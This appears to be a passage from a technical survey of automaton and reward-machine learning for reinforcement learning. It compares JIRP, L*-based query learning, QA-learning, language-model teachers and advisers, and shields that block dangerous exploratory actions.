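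JIRP saves environment steps but takes more computing time. Finding a smallest machine is NP-complete, and according to the paper, SAT solving doesn't scale to large problems. JIRP therefore also uses a faster learner that doesn't guarantee the smallest machine. To reduce the work further, it collects a batch of counterexamples before it infers a new machine, and it copies Q-values from the old machine to equivalent states of the new one.

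In one of the paper's tasks, a car must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stop on priority roads. It gets a reward only if it reaches its destination without breaking these rules. JIRP found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps. A hierarchical method and Q-learning with extra memory were still earning close to zero reward after as many as two million steps.

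### When choosing beats watching

With either approach, the agent has to stumble on the first reward. The difference lies in how they collect evidence after that.

As a rough rule, suppose L\* needs $N$ runs and each attempt succeeds with probability $a$. Choosing then takes about $N/a$ attempts. A passive learner has to wait for the rarest trace it needs, which takes about $1/p$ episodes if ordinary behaviour produces that trace with probability $p$. Choosing is cheaper when

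$$p < \frac{a}{N}.$$

Learning the office machine took L\* 39 runs. If the agent can produce any label at will, $a = 1$ and L\* does better than passive learning for traces that turn up less than once in 39 episodes. Random behaviour starts with a particular four-label sequence once in 81 episodes, so L\* has a modest advantage. For a particular eight-label sequence it is once in 6,561 episodes, and the advantage is large. But with ten unreliable moves per query, $a = 0.006$ and L\* needs about 6,450 attempts, by which time the passive learner will have seen almost everything it needs.

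The rule mostly fits Gaon and Brafman's results, in which L\* outperformed passive learning when the rewarded sequences were short or easy to produce.

The most direct comparison is between AFRAI-RL and JIRP-SAT, the version of JIRP with the solver. On the one task where both converged, AFRAI-RL needed about 11% fewer steps. On the other four, training stopped after at most 2 million steps, less than half of what JIRP-SAT needed on the task it did learn. Step counts also leave out the time JIRP-SAT spends in the solver. The results favour AFRAI-RL, but they don't show that queries are generally worthwhile.

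There are also ways to save steps other than a better automaton learner. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) introduces QR-Max, a relative of R-max. In one comparison with an unknown reward structure, its sample complexity was $1.6 \times 10^5$, against at least $1.4 \times 10^6$ for the alternatives. A version that receives the reward machine in advance cut sample complexity by two orders of magnitude relative to the best published alternatives, and in one case by three. Much of the potential saving therefore still depends on knowing the machine in advance.

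Muškardin's method, QA-learning, is for tasks where the state of the environment is hidden rather than the reward. Instead of asking queries, it collects traces during ordinary Q-learning. Every 1,000 episodes, a passive algorithm called IOAlergia infers an automaton from these traces, and the agent adds the automaton's state to what it observes. In an office where the agent saw only which room it was in, QA-learning found the shortest route, 12 steps, after 3,000 episodes. Deep learning methods with recurrent networks needed only 1,000 episodes, but they took between 51 and 80 seconds of computing, compared with about 3 for QA-learning.

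The automaton mattered more in a grid where gravity pulls the agent down half the time until the agent reaches a switch. QA-learning again took 3,000 episodes and learned to go to the switch first. Most of the deep learning agents kept moving up and reached the goal in only half of their test episodes. These figures come from the best of several training runs for each method, so they don't show how reliable each method is.

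### Cheaper answers

The simplest way to save steps is to never produce the same sequence twice. Answering a membership query can take up to 9,900 steps, so the agent should search its old traces first, but Gaon and Brafman's pseudocode doesn't include this search. The agent should save traces of failed attempts too, because if it tried to produce mco but produced moc, it has learned the rewards for m, mo and moc.

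L\* can also query a model of the environment's rewards. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats the common criticism that L\* needs an oracle, which practical settings lack, but cites work that uses a recurrent neural network as the oracle. An agent could train such a network on its traces, then let L\* query it as often as necessary without taking more steps in the environment.

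When L\* queries a neural network, it also learns the network's mistakes. Muškardin extracted automata from networks in a competition where the original language was unknown. For one network, an automaton with 18 states had an error rate of only 0.0002% on the validation data, but more thorough testing found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. He suspects that the language was regular but that the network had not generalised correctly to all sequences. For another network, increasing the automaton from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error rate only from 0.12% to 0.075%. A learner that queries a network should therefore stop early, or check each counterexample in the environment before it adds states.

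### Language models as teacher, adviser and learner

In L\*LM, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the language model Mixtral-8x7B a task description and have it answer membership queries about a robot on an 8×8 grid. The robot must reach a recharging tile and avoid lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off before recharging. For each query, the model reasons in writing and then answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". A cache stores the answers, so the learner never asks the same question twice.

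The learner also has two demonstrations of the task. A separate algorithm guesses which sequences are acceptable based on what the robot did and did not do in these demonstrations. Without queries to the language model, the learner failed to find an automaton as good as the true one within the allowed number of rounds. It generally did better when allowed more queries, up to 32 per round. But the language model wasn't enough by itself. Even when the description contained all the rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds with the demonstrations.

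Letting the language model answer "unsure" improved the results, because it otherwise tended to make up an answer when the description didn't cover a case. L\* can't use "unsure", so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recorded it as "no". This has the same drawback as giving up after a fixed number of attempts.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tested a learner based on a SAT solver. It finds two of the smallest automata that fit the known examples and asks about a sequence on which they disagree. In the JIRP example, "o earns 1 after c" and "o earns 1 after m" both fit the first two traces, so this learner could ask about co and eliminate one of them. It ignores "unsure" answers. The SAT-based learner did at least as well as L\* in every setting, including those where "unsure" was not allowed. They attribute this to L\* asking about many sequences that hardly matter, each of which is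 another chance for a wrong answer to enlarge the automaton.

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as an adviser instead. Its algorithm, LARL-RM, extends JIRP and makes no membership queries. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes an automaton meant to accept every sequence that might earn a reward. The SAT solver then searches only for reward machines that give no positive reward for any sequence the automaton rejects.

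Good advice can replace several experiments. Suppose the language model's advice is that only sequences with mail, then coffee, then the office can earn a reward. After the single trace (m, c, o), the solver can rule out every machine with one or two states, because each would also reward (o), (c, o) or (m, o). JIRP needed three more counterexamples to rule out the same machines.

In two case studies with a simulated car, LARL-RM converged 30% faster with a language model's advice than without it. Bad advice can slow learning, since an automaton that excludes a rewarded sequence also excludes the true reward machine. When a trace contradicts the automaton in this way, LARL-RM drops it and asks the language model for a new one, up to a fixed number of times. In a version that never asked again, wrong advice could make learning slower than no advice.

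In the 2026 experiments of Liu and colleagues, the language model is instead the learner and has an exact teacher. On the hardest group of simple regular expressions, gpt-oss-120B succeeded in 3.2% of runs with only random examples, 23.8% with counterexamples, and 38.1% when rounds of reflection and repair were added. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7% with the full method. Reflection and repair used extra tokens but no environment steps.

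These results don't make queries easier for a reinforcement learning agent to answer, because they rely on an exact teacher, which the agent lacks. One technique might still help. The teacher groups letters that have the same effect, so one counterexample can represent many strings. On expressions of medium difficulty, this raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%. When a reward machine has many labels, they form similar groups, because most labels change nothing in most states.

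### Queries that are dangerous to carry out

Some queries are dangerous as well as slow to answer by experiment. One question in the L\*LM experiments was whether a robot may visit red, red and blue tiles in that order, where red tiles are lava. The language model could answer "no" without risk, but an agent that answers its own queries would have to drive into the lava to find out.

L\* routinely makes such queries because it tries every label from every state. With four tile colours and one column per colour, the first table covers all 20 sequences of one or two tiles, and eight of them include red. A query can also be dangerous when its sequence doesn't include a hazard. If an agent needs 165 attempts to produce a sequence near a cliff, it fails 164 times, and it may fall off the cliff during any of those failures.

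AFRAI-RL adds to the problem because its agent ignores the environment's rewards, including large penalties, while it works on a membership query. If the query includes falling into a pit, the agent learns to fall in.

One safeguard is a *shield*, a program that blocks actions likely to break a safety rule. Shields normally require a model of the environment, but Muškardin learns that model from the agent's traces and updates it every 1,000 episodes. In his experiments, robots cross slippery grids with pits. The shield blocks an action if its chance of avoiding a pit for the next two steps is less than 95% of the best available action's chance.

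Such a shield can't prevent the first accidents, because it learns about pits from agents that fall into them. In one of the medium-sized grids, the agents fell in consistently at the start. Agents with a shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and those without one took about twice as long. In the three smallest grids, the shield barely changed the number of falls.

The shield also has to treat actions it has no data on as either safe or unsafe. Muškardin assumes they are safe during training, since the agent could not explore otherwise, and proposes blocking them after training. Membership queries often require the agent to try such actions, so a shield strict enough to prevent accidents would also block many of the queries.

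An agent that refuses a query still has to give L\* an answer, because each cell of the observation table needs a reward. If the agent records a refusal as "no reward", the answer may be false and L\* may add states to account for it. A SAT-based learner can leave the refused sequence out. The agent doesn't need to know what that sequence would have earned, as long as it will never be willing to perform it.
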